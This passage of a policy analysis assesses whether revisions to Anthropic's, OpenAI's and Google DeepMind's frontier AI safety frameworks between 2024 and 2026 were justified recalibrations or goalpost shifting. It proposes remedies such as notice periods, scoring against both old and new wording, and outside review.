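3. Did the company publish new evidence? Test results, an incident or a better account of how an attack would work all count. An argument that the company could have made when it wrote the rule does not.
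4. Did the company also score the model against the old wording? If it did, outsiders can see whether the change altered the verdict. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, but OpenAI still rated GPT-6 Astra under the existing text in September and found it Critical.
5. Did anyone outside the company review the change? A review is most useful if the reviewers can see unpublished results and comment before the change takes effect.
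6. Would the old text have required a different action? If not, the company had little to gain immediately. If so, it needs much better answers to the other questions.

These answers do not add up to a score. A change that spares a company an expensive safeguard may still be right if the company has published strong evidence and let outsiders check it.

### The tests applied

The table covers eight changes because Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in two ways that differ enough to list separately. It leaves out the fifth test because the result is the same for every change, since none of the companies has published an outside review of the new wording from before it took effect.

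| Change | Timing | Direction | New evidence | Scored against old wording | Old text required more | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replication tasks, October 2024 | Models well below | Looser, but with a new AI research threshold | Reasons only | Yes, with weak tests | No | Recalibration |
| OpenAI: persuasion, April 2025 | Models one level below | Looser | None | Earlier models only | Not yet | Unproven, poorly justified |
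| Anthropic: insider security, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard first applied | Looser | Reasons only | No | Possibly | Unproven, leaning towards goalpost shifting |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN threshold, September 2025 | After an alert, with the verdict on a model open | Mixed | Reasons, no figures | Unclear | Possibly | Unproven |
| Anthropic: pause commitment, February 2026 | Before it applied, but with higher thresholds in sight | Looser, with new reports | Lessons from experience | Yes, no pause due | Not yet | Goalpost shifting, done openly |
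| Anthropic: lower AI research threshold dropped, February 2026 | When the company could barely rule it out | Looser | Reasons only | Only up to Opus 4.6 | Possibly, for later models | Unproven, small practical effect |
| Anthropic: novel biological weapons, May 2026 | After a model neared it | Mixed, harder to reach overall | Reasons and test results | Partly | Little | Mostly recalibration |
| Anthropic: steady AI progress excluded, July 2026 | When progress was close to doubling | Looser | Reasons only | No | Probably not | Recalibration |

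The changes to the replication and insider security rules show how much timing matters. Both times, Anthropic loosened a rule and gave reasons but no new evidence. When it changed the replication rule in 2024, though, its models were far below the old trigger, and it published that finding. The insider security change came in 2025, when Anthropic was about to apply the security standard for the first time, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it already met the earlier wording.

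The July 2026 change excluded only cases where AI keeps progress steady, so it did not exclude Anthropic's, where progress had sped up. Its timing looks suspicious because it took effect a week before the date of an assessment that put AI progress at just under double the normal rate. But the company declared the threshold met four months later, so the new wording did not prevent that finding, even if Anthropic had meant it to.

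### Three hard verdicts

#### The pause commitment

Anthropic had no new evidence that dangerous abilities began at a higher level than it had thought. It dropped the promise because it believed that pausing alone could do more harm than good. The change is therefore goalpost shifting under the definition above, which doesn't require a company to act dishonestly or even wrongly.

GovAI and Mowshowitz both thought it better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to keep one it would not honour, though Mowshowitz still held the company responsible for breaking it.

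The change may have made a practical difference by November. Version 2.2 of the policy required ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that its current version of that threshold had been met. As recently as August, it had been protecting its weights only to the ASL-3 standard, so under the old policy it might have had to pause or use the escape clause.

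The two definitions use different baselines, however. The old one used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one meant roughly a thousandfold gain. The current policy uses the company's own normal rate and gives an 81-fold gain as an example of a doubling. Anthropic has not published a measurement of its recent progress under the old definition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old promise would have applied.

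#### The lower threshold for AI research

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that its models had crossed this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for dramatic acceleration.

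The timing is bad, but keeping the old text might have made little difference in practice. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as that statement. Its best models already had ASL-3 security. In version 3.0 it also added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which requires regular reporting.

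There was also a good argument against the old threshold. As METR later pointed out, AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing any researcher. But this is a reason to write a better early threshold, and Anthropic did not write one, though its current policy says that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research.

#### Novel biological weapons

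ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms and policies, records that Anthropic called the May 2026 rewording a clarification. In its changelog, Anthropic wrote that the change "revises" the threshold. Both descriptions have some basis. The wording did change, but Anthropic had already used the narrower reading in April to judge Mythos Preview.

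The first test should therefore use the April date, but the company still does badly on it. It first published the reading in the system card of a model that might have crossed the threshold without it. It then changed the text two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, when it probably had a good idea where that model would fall. It later placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of the new wording.

Anthropic does better on the fourth test. It admitted that many models would meet the old wording on a very literal reading, which is also the best evidence that the wording was bad. A threshold that a model can cross just by making scientists more productive does not identify dangerous models. Anthropic also gained little from the change, except that it no longer had to say its security fell short of its own advice to the industry.

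### Where the tests fail

None of the tests can separate mixed motives. Anthropic may have sincerely believed that a few well-placed employees added little to the risk of novices making weapons, and also wanted to release Claude Opus 4 on time. Even its staff may not know which motive decided the matter.

The second test is inconclusive when a company loosens one duty and tightens another. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and added Risk Reports. Google DeepMind changed its CBRN threshold in the same revision that added one for manipulation. Readers can judge each duty separately and then ask which is likely to apply to the company's next model. A new duty that requires little now doesn't make up for losing a demanding one that was about to apply.

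A company can also change what a rule requires by reinterpreting it, and if its thresholds are vague enough, it may never need to reword them. OpenAI reinterpreted a rule with GPT-5.3-Codex when it announced that a safeguard applied only to models with long-range autonomy. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the company has to log changes to the policy's text but not new interpretations of it. The six tests also work on interpretations, but only if the company publishes those interpretations.

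Judging one revision at a time also misses gradual drift. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model would have needed ASL-3 protections if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In 2024, Anthropic demoted that trigger and added one for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher" (quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the revision). In 2026, it dropped the newer trigger. Each change had a reason, and neither removed a safeguard from an existing model. But together they moved the trigger from tasks that take an expert less than a day to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with only the sabotage threshold in between. Outsiders should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one.

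### Possible remedies

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making the safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This rule against goalpost shifting covers only those goals. Anthropic could apply it to its thresholds too, but outsiders would still need a way to check whether the company had followed it.

#### Notice periods

A notice period would let people object before a change takes effect. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy only "prior to or on its effective date", so it can make changes without notice. OpenAI (2025) gave some warning when it announced in February 2025 that it would publish "refinements to our risk thresholds" later that year, but it didn't say what the new wording would be.

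A stronger rule would have companies publish the exact text of any loosening 30 days before it takes effect, but let them tighten a rule at once. Anthropic would then have had to meet its old insider standard when it released Claude Opus 4, or wait about three more weeks. AI development can move faster than a 30-day notice period, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. But that speed is a much stronger reason to let companies add safeguards quickly than to let them remove requirements quickly.

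Companies can accept fixed delays. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the delay over time.

#### Scoring against both versions

A company that changes a threshold's wording could report its verdict under both the old and new versions for, say, a year. Anthropic's July revision shows how this would work. Suppose AI capabilities normally grow 9-fold a year and would have slowed to 3-fold without AI tools, but the tools keep growth at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because 3-fold growth takes two years to reach 9-fold, but it is no faster than normal. Anthropic does not count this case under the July wording, though some readers might have counted it under the earlier one. Publishing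 both multiples, 2 and 1, would show what the revision had changed.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* warns that testing models before release is already expensive and encourages companies to rush. Anthropic also says that its most accurate tests change often, so it may no longer run the ones an old threshold relied on. Companies could avoid most of this cost by judging their existing results against the old wording instead of running new tests. This is probably the cheapest remedy, and it would have answered the main open question about Google DeepMind's 2025 rewrite, but companies would still be scoring their own results.

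#### Outside approval

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were right. Nobody outside the company can block a revision.

GovAI suggested that Anthropic require its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. This would add a check with little added burden, but boards are responsible for the company's success as well as its safety. GovAI also wanted the company to promise to work with independent reviewers.

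The usual objection to outside review is that no organisation is ready to do it. An Anthropic employee said this about audits in an online discussion of the 2024 rewrite. Someone from METR answered that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. METR's later experience supports that answer. It reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice in 2026 but could not publish much of its best evidence. Reviewers could start with changes to thresholds, which are rarer than model releases and involve fewer trade secrets.

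OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. It did not say whether they would have to approve the new framework or would only advise on it.

#### Thresholds set by law

A law could stop companies from rewriting the rules that bind them, and it would apply to their rivals too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now support more regulation. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether those arguments are good enough. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei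 published principles for legislation the same day.

Legislators, like the companies, would be writing thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them, and laws are harder to correct than company policies. They may also choose thresholds that are easy to measure, such as computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI notes that its legal framework depends on specific thresholds for computing power, while its voluntary one does not. In its October proposals, OpenAI suggests agreeing on basic safeguards now and strengthening the rules as capabilities evolve. Legislators would then have to revisit the rules repeatedly, and companies would lobby them each time.

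A law could instead regulate how companies change their thresholds. It could require them to publish looser wording before it takes effect, report results under both the old and new wording for a fixed period, and record changes in how they interpret a threshold as well as changes to its text. Companies could still correct mistakes, and legislators would not have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so these requirements would add fairly little.
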